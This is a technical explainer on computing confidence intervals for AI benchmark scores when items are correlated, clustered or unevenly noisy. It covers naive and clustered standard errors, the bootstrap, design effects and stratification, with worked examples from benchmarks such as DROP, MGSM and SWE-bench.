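# Confidence intervals for AI evaluations when the data are correlated, clustered or unevenly noisy

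## What an error bar on an evaluation score claims

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists of items, each a single question or task, and a rule for grading the model's output. The model makes one or more attempts at every item, the rule turns each attempt into a number (often 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and the headline score is the average. A model that gets 400 of 500 items right scores 80%.

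A different 500 items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The same 500 items might also produce a different score if the model answered them again, since language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. An error bar gives the likely size of such differences. The usual formula assumes the items are independent draws, meaning that the model's result on one item carries no information about its result on another. Evaluation data often violates this assumption, for example when ten questions concern one text or a single AI judge grades every answer. The error bar is then usually too short, and a two-point lead that is only noise can look real. Social scientists faced the same problem earlier, and evaluators have begun to use their methods, such as clustered standard errors.

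### The standard error and the 95% interval

An error bar makes sense only if there is a true value that the score can differ from. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defines one by assuming that the items are a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of possible items. The true value, μ, is the model's average score over that whole set, and the observed score, s̄, estimates it. Anthropic, where Miller works, calls the larger set a "question universe" in its plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024).

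The standard error is the estimated standard deviation of the score over repetitions of the evaluation, each with a fresh sample of items. For n items with scores s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

With right-or-wrong scores, the standard error is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). For a score of 80% on 500 items, it is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points.

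By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. The 95% confidence interval is therefore s̄ ± 1.96 × SE, which here is 80% ± 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. This is the naive interval, which is right if all observations are independent draws from one distribution.

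The "95%" describes the procedure used to compute the interval. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with new items, about 95% of the resulting intervals should contain μ. The share that actually contain μ is called the interval's coverage. Nobody can observe coverage in a single real evaluation, because μ is unknown, so statisticians measure it by simulating evaluations of an artificial model whose true score they set. A 95% interval with a coverage of 0.80 misses μ 20% of the time instead of 5%.

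Many published bars instead extend one standard error on each side, from 78.2% to 81.8% in the example. About 68% of a normal distribution lies within one standard error of its mean, so such a bar misses μ roughly one time in three. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, warns that readers still treat it as almost certain to contain μ, and advises them to double its length by eye.

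Error bars look the same on a chart whether they show 95% intervals or ±1 standard error. The difference matters most when readers compare two models by looking for overlap. Suppose two scores are independent, have equal standard errors, and have bars that just touch. If the bars show 95% intervals, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 0.6% of the time. If they show ±1 standard error, the figure is about 16%, because the gap is only twice each score's standard error and the standard error of the difference is √2 times each score's.

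### Where independence enters the formula

The exact variance of an average has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(s_i)+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(s_i,s_j)\Big)$$

The naive formula keeps the first sum and sets the second, the covariances between different items, to zero. With 500 items, the first sum has 500 terms and the second has 249,500. An average correlation of 0.002 across those pairs, too small to notice in any one pair, doubles the variance and makes the correct error bar 41% longer.

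Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 500 items are 100 text passages with five questions each, and that the model gets either all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong. The evaluation then has only 100 independent observations, so the correct standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points, and the interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The naive interval of ±3.5 points would contain the true value only about 62% of the time.

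### The ordinary bootstrap

Many evaluators skip the formula and use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recomputing a score on many artificial datasets made from the observed one. In its ordinary form it works like this:

1. Take the n observed item scores.
2. Draw n of them at random with replacement, so that some items appear two or three times and others (about 37% of them) not at all.
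3. Compute the score on this artificial dataset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain average, where the formula gives the same answer. Its advantage is that the same procedure also works for measures with no convenient formula.

When the items really are independent, it works. Indeed's *bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company's engineering blog, describes a simulation of a model with a true accuracy of 70%, with 2,000 trials for each setting and 5,000 artificial datasets per trial. Coverage was 95.2% with 100 items, 96.0% with 200 and 95.2% with 400. The simulation's own noise is about half a point, so all three figures are compatible with 95%. The average width of the interval fell from 17.8 points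 at 100 items to 9.0 at 400, as one would expect from the square root of n in the formula. (Smaller test sets are a harder case: Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items.)

But step 2 of that simulation draws items one at a time, so every artificial dataset is a set of independent draws, whatever the original data looked like. In the passage example, this breaks up the groups of five questions. The number of right answers then varies like the number of heads in 500 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The resulting spread is 1.8 points, which matches the naive formula and is less than half the correct figure. Nothing in the output would alert the analyst to the error. Agreement between the formula and the ordinary bootstrap is no evidence that either is right, because both assume the items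 are independent.

### How evaluation data breaks the assumption

The passage example is a case of a shared source, which is a text, template, code repository or anything else that a group of items has in common. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and a model's results on the questions from one rule are nearly all alike. At 75% accuracy, the naive 95% interval is ±1.2 points. Correcting for the shared rules widens it to ±7.5 points, because the several thousand questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. Three leading models scored within a point of one another, so the benchmark cannot tell which is better.

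Observations can also be correlated through their order in time, with neighboring observations resembling each other more than distant ones. When an AI agent repairs a program over a long series of steps, a wrong diagnosis near the start can cause the next twenty to fail. Those twenty failures are closer to one independent observation than to twenty. The results of separate calls to a model can also depend on the order of the calls. Indeed's recipe explicitly assumes that no service keeps state between calls and that no cache reuses earlier answers.

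Attempts are nested in items whenever a model tries each item more than once. Engineers at Anthropic ran ten attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, for a total of 2,270 results. If a model solved every problem either always or never, the last nine attempts at each would add no information, and a formula that treated all 2,270 results as independent would give an error bar about 3.2 times too short. Miller rules out this kind of pooling for the same reason. The engineers were studying the effect of computer memory, and scores rose as the agent got more of it. All attempts under one memory setting share that shift, so running more of them does not average it out.

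Factors are crossed when every member of one set is paired with every member of another, as when several AI judges all grade the same answers. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges, but their errors coincided so often that they provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. Prompts and models can be crossed in the same way. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reused 350 prompts across eight model variants and three test conditions, then analyzed the 8,830 responses as independent. Its limitations section estimates that they were equivalent to about 1,716 independent responses and that the published intervals were roughly 2.3 times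 too narrow. The main effects kept their direction in a test that accounted for the repeated prompts, so the error affected the stated precision rather than the findings.

A larger test set doesn't fix a naive confidence interval when the whole evaluation uses one prompt and one judge. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show that the interval's coverage gets worse as items are added. The interval shrinks, but the error from the choice of prompt, judge and temperature (the setting that controls a model's randomness) stays the same size.

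Unequal noise, or heteroscedasticity, is a separate problem that can occur even when all items are independent. A model's score on a single attempt has a variance of 0.25 if it has an even chance of solving the item, and about 0.01 if it has a 99% chance. This doesn't invalidate the usual standard error for a plain average over randomly sampled items, because the observed spread of scores already includes the average amount of noise. It does cause errors when the noise varies with another variable in the analysis. For instance, if long tasks are noisier than short ones, the usual formula gives the wrong standard error for the slope of a line fitted to scores against task length.

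### Current reporting practice

Most published evaluations report no uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without formal peer review, so it provides little evidence about the charts that accompany new models.

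Newer counts in other areas are not much better. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reported results from evaluations of AI in hiring were point estimates with no measure of uncertainty. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 results in 31 formats. An average of 30% of rows per format gave the number of samples behind an uncertainty estimate. Without that number, a reader often cannot reconstruct even the naive interval.

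Arawjo cites proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that call for confidence intervals, but adds that such calls often don't recommend a method.

AI developers now publish error bars more often, and Arawjo credits them for it in a post on error bars, but it is hard to tell what the bars mean. Almost all the bars Arawjo found showed standard errors, and most were not clearly labeled. Scale AI printed a plus-or-minus figure that its full leaderboard called only a "range". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identified its bars as standard errors in only two views of its interactive chart. The only report Arawjo found with clearly labeled 95% intervals came from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete.

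Anthropic labelled the error bars on some recent results as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems", but did not state whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval, or at what level. The wording also leaves unclear what was resampled. If the procedure redraws attempts and keeps the problems fixed, the bar reflects the model's randomness between runs but leaves out the variation due to the choice of problems.

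## Which population the interval describes

For the same score, a bootstrap that resamples attempts and one that resamples problems produce error bars of different lengths. Both can be correct because they describe different target populations. A target population is the wider set of items, sources or conditions to which the evaluator wants the score to apply. Miller assumes an unlimited supply of similar questions, but evaluators can choose other populations.

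### Twelve repositories, four intervals

Suppose a coding benchmark takes 20 tasks from each of 12 code repositories, 240 in all. An agent attempts each task four times. Each task's score is the share of attempts that succeed, and the average score is 60%.

Suppose also that the variance in task scores has three known sources. The repositories' true success rates have a variance of 0.02, or a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Tasks within a repository vary around its rate with a variance of 0.10. Luck in the four attempts adds 0.03 to the variance of each task's score.

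The length of the error bar now depends on what a repetition of the evaluation would replace:

| A repetition uses | Variance of the score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| the same 240 tasks, with new attempts | 0.03/240 | 60% ± 2.2 points |
| 20 new tasks from each of the same 12 repositories | (0.10 + 0.03)/240 | 60% ± 4.6 points |
| 240 new tasks, drawn at random from the 12 repositories combined | (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03)/240 | 60% ± 4.9 points |
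| 20 tasks from each of 12 new repositories | 0.02/12 + (0.10 + 0.03)/240 | 60% ± 9.2 points |

A contest that ranks agents on exactly these tasks needs the ±2.2 interval. A company that maintains exactly these repositories and will have new bugs in them needs the ±4.6. Anyone who wants to say how well the agent fixes software in general needs the ±9.2. That interval should be a little wider in practice, because 12 repositories give only a rough estimate of how much repositories differ. The naive interval, computed from the 240 task scores, is ±4.9, which is correct for someone who pools the 12 repositories and draws tasks from the pool one at a time.

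Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses a textbook formula from survey sampling that connects most of these cases. If an evaluation draws t of the T sources in the population, and V of the N items in each source, the variance of the score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t}+\Big(1-\frac{V}{N}\Big)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{tV}$$

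where σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² the variance between items within a source, and σ_a² the attempt noise in an item's score. The factors in parentheses are finite-population corrections. They reduce the variance as the sample takes in more of the population, because the part already in the sample can't cause a surprise.

If the 12 repositories are the whole population, t/T is 1 and the first term disappears. If the 20 tasks are also the only tasks each repository has, V/N is 1 and only attempt noise remains. If the 12 repositories instead come from a population of 24, half of the first term remains, and with a large supply of tasks the interval is ±7.3 points. Leaving out the corrections made Qiu's predictions of the score's relative spread on SWE-bench 25–35% too high.

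In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. They compared methods for estimating the two in simulations and on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's announcement, *New Report*, the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily long ones for benchmark accuracy, because it includes variation from the choice of questions. In Miller's illustration, with one attempt per question and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of questions contributes a third of the variance. The correct interval for the fixed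 benchmark would then be 18% shorter than the usual one.

NIST points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, and it leaves the evaluator to choose which measure to use. But the definition of generalized accuracy doesn't specify whether "similar" items come from the same repositories or from new ones, and in the example above, one choice makes the interval twice as wide as the other.

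### The argument for clustering

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap treat whole sources as the units that a repetition would redraw. The case for using them goes like this:

1. An interval describes how much the score would vary if someone repeated the evaluation.
2. Claims about a model reach beyond the listed items.
3. New items of the relevant kind would come from new sources.
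4. Therefore the calculation must let the sources vary.

Psychologists had a version of this argument in the 1970s. Experimenters would test a few dozen people on a list of words, treating the people as a random sample but the words as fixed. Their statistics supported claims about new people reading the same words, but they drew conclusions about language. Herbert Clark criticized this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). He reanalyzed a 1970 experiment in which people had apparently recognized words with several meanings faster than other words. When he treated both the people and the words as samples, only the effect of how common a word is remained reliable.

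Using simulations, Forster and Dickinson found in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) that a test allowing for only one of the two sources of variation, people or words, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. They also found that the combined tests Clark had proposed were very conservative when the words differed little from one another.

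Brain-imaging researchers later met the same problem with their stimuli. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (2017) reports that standardized effects became much smaller once the analysis treated the stimuli as a sample, although the studies had fairly large numbers of participants. The paper attributes this to short stimulus lists and recommends longer ones. Extra attempts in an AI evaluation can't make up for having few tasks or few repositories, just as extra participants can't make up for having few stimuli.

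### What counts as a repetition

Almost everyone agrees that an interval describes variation over repetitions, but they disagree about what counts as a repetition. Economists have debated this in detail. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why researchers cluster their data by state but not by gender. The usual justification, that people in the same group have correlated outcomes, applies to both.

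In the older, model-based view, every state has a random effect, and repeating the study would give each state a new one. Researchers must then cluster by state even if they have a random sample of individuals from all fifty. Abadie and colleagues instead assume a fixed, finite population, where only the units sampled and the units treated vary between repetitions. Clustering is then necessary if whole clusters were sampled and others left out, or if treatments went to clusters rather than individuals. Correlation within clusters doesn't make it necessary by itself. A random sample of people doesn't need clustering just because neighbors have similar incomes, and tasks drawn one at a time from a pool of 12 repositories don't need it just because tasks from one repository resemble each other.

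Unnecessary clustering makes intervals too long, sometimes by a lot. In the paper's 2017 version, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million in 100 clusters, with a treatment that raised outcomes in half the clusters and lowered them in the other half. They drew 10,000 random samples of individuals. The ordinary intervals had accurate coverage, but the clustered ones contained the true average far more often than 95% of the time. In census data on 2.6 million Americans, the standard error for the link between college attendance and earnings was 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. A new estimator, which took into account that every state was in the data, gave 0.0035. By that standard, the ordinary interval was too short and the clustered one was almost eight times as long as it should have been.

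The common advice to compute both standard errors and report the larger one therefore doesn't work as a general rule. An evaluator also can't tell from the scores what share of all sources the benchmark includes. The results from 12 repositories would look the same whether the population had 12 repositories or 12,000. Abadie and colleagues note that, for clustered sampling in general, this information has to come from outside the sample.

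Under their framework, clustering benchmark scores can still be necessary. If the claim is about software in general, 12 repositories are a tiny share of the population, so the conventional clustered formula is close to correct. Miller's recommendation also depends on the sampling, since it covers questions that enter an evaluation in related groups. The point about treatments applies to AI evaluation too. Someone who tests one prompt on six repositories and a second prompt on the other six has to cluster even if the claim covers only these 12, because a different split could have favored the other prompt.

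### When the benchmark is the whole population

Sometimes a claim is only about the items in the evaluation. A developer may run a fixed test suite to check whether a new version of a model has broken anything, and a contest may define the winner as whoever scores highest on a published list. In both cases the items are the whole population, so the interval should cover only the variation between repeated attempts at the same items.

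Most people who quote benchmark scores want to draw conclusions about tasks outside the benchmark. With 400 attempts per task instead of four, the ±2.2 points in the repository example would shrink to ±0.2. An agent half a point ahead would then probably be better at those 240 tasks, but they already have solutions, and people buy coding agents to solve new ones. A developer who announces that a model is better at programming is making a claim about other tasks, and an interval for the fixed list doesn't support that claim.

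The objection is stronger when it concerns only the sources. The company with 12 repositories of its own has the whole population of sources, though not of tasks. If the company clustered by repository, it would get ±9.2 points when ±4.6 is correct, and it might reject a useful agent as unproven.

### When the design fixes the mix

Sometimes new items would not bring a new mix of sources, because the evaluator has decided the mix in advance. An exam might always contain 40% easy, 30% medium and 30% hard questions. Each category is then a stratum, and the evaluator can calculate the error separately within each one. If stratum ℓ has weight w_ℓ in the score, n_ℓ items and a standard deviation of s_ℓ among its item scores, then

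$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_\ell \frac{w_\ell^2\,s_\ell^2}{n_\ell}}$$

Differences between the strata don't appear in the formula, since every repetition includes the same share of each. With the repositories as strata, this formula gives the ±4.6 points in the table.

Qiu tested how much this matters using MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. The problems have no labels for shared sources, but each has a subject and a difficulty level, which together divide the set into 35 cells. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then repeatedly drew artificial evaluations from 350 of them, using the other 150 to estimate how strongly scores correlated within cells. In one design, each evaluation contained all the problems from 12 cells, so one draw might be heavy on hard geometry and the next on easy algebra. The naive 95% interval contained the true score 58% of the time. In the other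 design, every draw had the same mix of cells, and coverage was 99%.

Coverage of 99% means the 95% interval was longer than necessary, and stratification can explain the excess. The intraclass correlation ρ, the share of score variance that lies between groups, was 0.40 for the cells. If the fixed mix of cells removes that 40% of the variance but the naive formula still includes it, the interval is 1/√0.6, or about 1.29, times as long as it should be. For a normal distribution, that gives coverage of about 98.9%.

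The experiment also shows why a high ρ is not evidence that items share sources. The problems in a cell had only their subject and level in common, yet the standard correction for clustering appeared to work very well in the design with the changing mix. It predicted that the score's standard deviation would be 3.14 times as large as with the fixed mix, and the measured ratio was 2.87. Widening the naive intervals by the predicted factor raised coverage from 58% to 95%. An analyst who saw only those results might wrongly conclude that each cell was a family of related problems, but the undercoverage disappeared when Qiu held the mix constant.

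Any grouping that predicts the scores will produce a high ρ. If someone sorts a benchmark's items by how many earlier models solved them and cuts the list into ten groups, scores will be similar within each group, even if its items come from different authors and cover unrelated topics. Putting all the right answers in one group and all the wrong answers in another gives a ρ of 1. Qiu calls the formula an accounting identity because it fits whenever some grouping explains variance.

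To tell whether shared sources are the cause, an evaluator needs to know how the items were produced and which labels would change if the evaluation were repeated. Qiu advises first holding subject and difficulty fixed, then estimating ρ for the templates, passages or repositories that still vary. This order can change the estimate substantially. In the SWE-bench data, the typical ρ for repositories fell from about 0.034 to 0.012 after Qiu removed differences in task difficulty.

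Stratifying does not help when the evaluator wants to generalize beyond the sampled sources. An exam's five difficulty levels can be a complete list, since a new version would use the same five. Twelve repositories are a complete list only if the evaluator is interested in just those twelve. Giving each repository a fixed share of the tasks makes the score more stable but provides no information about other repositories.

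### When nobody drew the items at random

Benchmark builders don't sample sources at random, although the premise that new items would come from new sources suggests that they do. They choose a repository because it is well known, has usable tests or permits copying. Miller's larger set of questions is unseen, so nobody can check whether the benchmark resembles a random draw from it.

Psychologists raised the same objection against Clark. Schuurman's seminar slides (2011) summarize a reply by Raaijmakers and colleagues, who argued that experimenters often select words deliberately and match them between conditions, and that careful matching removes much of the bias from treating words as fixed. Comparing two AI models on identical items is an even closer match, since an item that is hard for both has little effect on the difference between their scores. But if one agent does better on web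 frameworks and the other on numerical libraries, the size of the lead, and perhaps its direction, still depends on which repositories are in the benchmark. Miller therefore also gives a clustered formula for paired differences.

The lack of a random draw is a serious problem for any claim about new items, but it is no reason to prefer the naive interval, which also assumes random sampling and further assumes that each item was drawn separately. A clustered interval describes the uncertainty if other repositories differ from these 12 about as much as the 12 differ from each other. If all 12 are popular Python projects, the interval doesn't cover the difference between Python and other languages. An evaluator who finds even this conditional claim about other repositories too strong can report the ±4.6 points and name the 12 repositories to which it applies.

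## Items that share a source

In the repository example, the naive interval was ±4.9 points, but an evaluator who wanted to generalize to new repositories needed ±9.2. To calculate the wider interval from the naive one, the evaluator needs only the number of tasks from each repository and the correlation between scores on tasks from the same repository.

### The design effect

Suppose an evaluation has G sources with m items each, so that n = Gm. Every item score has variance σ². Scores from different sources are uncorrelated, and any two scores from the same source have correlation ρ. In the exact formula for the variance of an average, each item then contributes σ², and each ordered pair of items from the same source contributes ρσ². Every item has m − 1 partners in its source, which makes n(m − 1) pairs:

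$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The naive variance is σ²/n. The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in groups. Economists call the same expression the Moulton factor (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, *Cluster-Robust Inference*, 2022). The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22.5% wider (example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026).

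The correlation ρ is also the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that lies between sources. Suppose each source shifts the scores of all its items by the same random amount, with variance σ_b², and the rest of each score varies independently, with variance σ_w². Two items from the same source share only this shift, so their covariance is σ_b² and their correlation is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

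In the repository example, ρ is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03), or 0.133. With 20 tasks per repository, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.133 = 3.53. Its square root is 1.88, and 1.88 × 4.9 gives the ±9.2 points.

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision. Here it is 240/3.53, or 68 tasks. This number describes only the variance of an average, but some evaluators also put it into an exact formula for counts of successes and failures, as if the 240 correlated results were 68 independent ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls this substitution a first-order heuristic. The paper is about tests for harmful behavior, whose prompts often come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.

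The model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, is one example. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced at least one response rated more harmful than a fixed refusal. Because responses to the same prompt share a source, the 1,640 responses carry as much information as between 328 independent responses (if ρ, the correlation between responses to the same prompt, is 1) and 1,640 (if ρ is 0). The card doesn't report how many responses were rated more harmful than the refusal, so a reader can't calculate ρ or even the share of responses that were harmful.

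### More items or more sources

The variance can also be written with G and m separated:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\Big)$$

Adding items to the existing sources shrinks only the second term in the parentheses. The effective sample size therefore can't exceed G/ρ, however many items are added. With 12 repositories and a ρ of 0.133, the limit is about 90 independent tasks.

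Qiu measured how much this matters on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that uses templates to generate many versions of each grade-school math problem. For the small mathematics model Qiu tested, ρ was about 0.74, so if the model solved one version of a problem, it usually solved the others. Qiu then drew artificial evaluations of 100 problems each. The standard deviation of the score was 2.65 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions of each. The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

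The naive standard error for the ten-template evaluations was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by the square root of the design effect, √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77, gives 9.4 points, close to the standard deviation Qiu measured. With ρ this high, increasing the number of versions per template from five to ten would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

New sources usually cost more than new items, since someone has to find a passage or set up a repository before writing questions about it. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a rule for this trade-off in medical trials that assign treatments to whole groups, such as clinics. For a fixed budget, the best number of members per group is

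$$m=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a source}}{\text{cost of an item}}}$$

If setting up a source costs ten times as much as adding an item, the rule gives about 17 items per source when ρ is 0.034, the typical figure for repositories in SWE-bench, and about two when ρ is 0.74.

### Sources of different sizes

Benchmarks rarely have the same number of items in every source. A source with m_c items has m_c(m_c − 1) ordered pairs, so large sources contribute far more correlated pairs than small ones. Repeating the derivation with these counts gives

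$$\text{design effect}=1+\Big(\frac{\sum_c m_c^2}{n}-1\Big)\rho$$

The sum of the squared source sizes, divided by n, replaces m. This is the expected size of the source that a randomly chosen item comes from. It equals the mean size across sources multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by their mean.

Suppose a 100-question benchmark has nine passages with five questions each and one passage with 55. The mean size is 10, but the formula uses the size-weighted mean, which is 32.5. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 7.3 and the effective sample size is 14. Using 10 instead would give a design effect of 2.8 and an effective sample size of 36.

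Guides disagree about whether the mean size is good enough. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes it as a reasonable approximation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends it only when sizes vary little, and suggests the largest size as a cautious alternative. Rutterford and colleagues note that the mean always understates the effect of clustering, and recommend a correction once the coefficient of variation exceeds 0.23. At that threshold, the size in the formula is only about 5% above the mean, so using the mean does no harm when the variation is smaller. In the example with one large passage, the coefficient of variation is 1.5.

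### The clustered standard error

The design effect requires an estimate of ρ and assumes that ρ is the same for every pair of items in a source. The clustered standard error needs neither the estimate nor the assumption because it is computed from totals for each source.

Let U_c be the sum of s − μ over all items in source c. The error in the score, s̄ − μ, is exactly the sum of all the U_c divided by n. If the sources are independent, the variance of that sum is the sum of the separate variances. Each U_c is zero on average, so its variance is the expected value of U_c². Nobody knows μ, but s̄ can stand in for it, which turns the differences into residuals and gives

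$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Big)^2}$$

The residuals within a source are summed before squaring, so those with opposite signs cancel, while those with the same sign add up to a large total. Expanding the square gives the squared residuals, which make up the naive variance, plus the products of residuals for every pair of items in the same source. Miller writes the formula in this expanded form.

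A tiny dataset shows the arithmetic. A model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets 3, 3, 0 and 1 right. Its score is 7/12, or 0.583. At that rate it would get 1.75 right per passage, so the sum of a passage's residuals is its number of right answers minus 1.75:

| Passage | Right answers | Sum of residuals | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
| B | 3 | 1.25 | 1.5625 |
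| C | 0 | −1.75 | 3.0625 |
| D | 1 | −0.75 | 0.5625 |

The squares add up to 6.75, so the clustered standard error is √6.75/12, or 0.217. (Miller's version gives 0.221, because its naive part divides by n − 1 where the formula above divides by n.) This is 1.46 times the naive standard error of 0.149. The square of 1.46 is about 2.12, so the 12 questions give about as much information as 5.7 independent ones.

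The naive formula gives 0.149 however the seven right answers are spread across the passages. If the model had instead got 2, 2, 2 and 1 questions right on the four passages, the clustered standard error would have been 0.072, less than half the naive one. A smaller clustered error can arise by chance when there are only four passages. It can also result from the benchmark's design, for instance if the writers always include one easy and one hard question per passage. The scores within a passage are then negatively correlated, and the design effect is below 1.

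The same residuals provide an estimate of ρ. In the original data, the average product of residuals for two questions on the same passage is 0.160, and the average squared residual is 0.243. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimate of 0.66, which implies a design effect of 2.31. For sources of equal size, this method and the clustered formula give the same result, apart from the choice between n and n − 1.

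### What the formula assumes

The clustered standard error allows any pattern of correlation within a source. Some pairs of items can be nearly identical and others unrelated, and some items can be noisier than others. The key assumption, according to MacKinnon and colleagues, is that the sources are independent of each other.

That assumption can fail when the sources are related. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 original problems. Each problem has a template at two of the levels, and half the problems also have one at the third. An evaluator who clusters by template would treat an easier and a harder version of the same problem as independent. Clustering by original problem avoids this.

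Defining the source too narrowly is generally more dangerous than defining it too broadly. In simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, too narrow a definition led to many false positives, and the problem got worse as the sample grew while the number of sources stayed the same. Too broad a definition made tests less able to detect real effects and also caused some false positives, especially when few sources were left. They mention two common rules of thumb, which are to use the broadest feasible grouping or the one that gives the largest standard error. The first rule is risky when it leaves only a handful of sources.

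The formula also needs many sources. Each source supplies a single squared total, which is a very poor estimate of that source's variance, and the errors average out only over a large number of sources. Ten thousand questions about four passages therefore count as a sample of four. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) describes the cluster, rather than the observation, as the basic unit of inference, and the theory behind the method assumes that the number of clusters grows without limit.

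The most widely used version of the formula partly compensates by multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1). For the four passages, this raises the standard error from 0.217 to 0.25. With several hundred passages, it would make almost no difference. With a single source, the uncorrected formula fails because the residuals sum to zero, which makes the standard error zero.

### Miller's measurements

Miller gave the first prominent demonstration with real language models, computing naive and clustered standard errors from the same results on three benchmarks. DROP's questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a passage of text. RACE-H consists of reading-comprehension questions from high-school English exams. MGSM has 250 grade-school math problems, each translated into ten languages, so all translations of a problem share a source.

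The standard errors and ratios below are Miller's. The effective sample sizes and values of ρ are calculated from the formulas above, assuming that all sources in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Items | Sources | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
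| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 | 0.09 |

DROP has by far the most questions of the three, but RACE-H is equivalent to almost three times as many independent questions as DROP. If the clustered standard errors are right, a naive 95% interval covers the true score only about 48% of the time on DROP, about 70% on MGSM and about 93% on RACE-H. Ignoring the fact that questions share passages would therefore do little harm on RACE-H.

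All three benchmarks have an effective sample size larger than their number of sources, because a second question on a passage still adds some information. Averaging the scores within each DROP passage and treating the averages as 588 observations is a valid way to compute a standard error, but DROP's effective sample size is larger than 588.

Miller concludes that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow on reading-comprehension benchmarks.

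### Why some corrections are large and others small

The number of items per source and the correlation among those items both contribute to the gap between DROP and RACE-H. DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H has about three. RACE-H's ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 1.10 if it had 16 questions per passage and kept its low ρ. DROP's ratio would also be about 1.5 if it had only three questions per passage.

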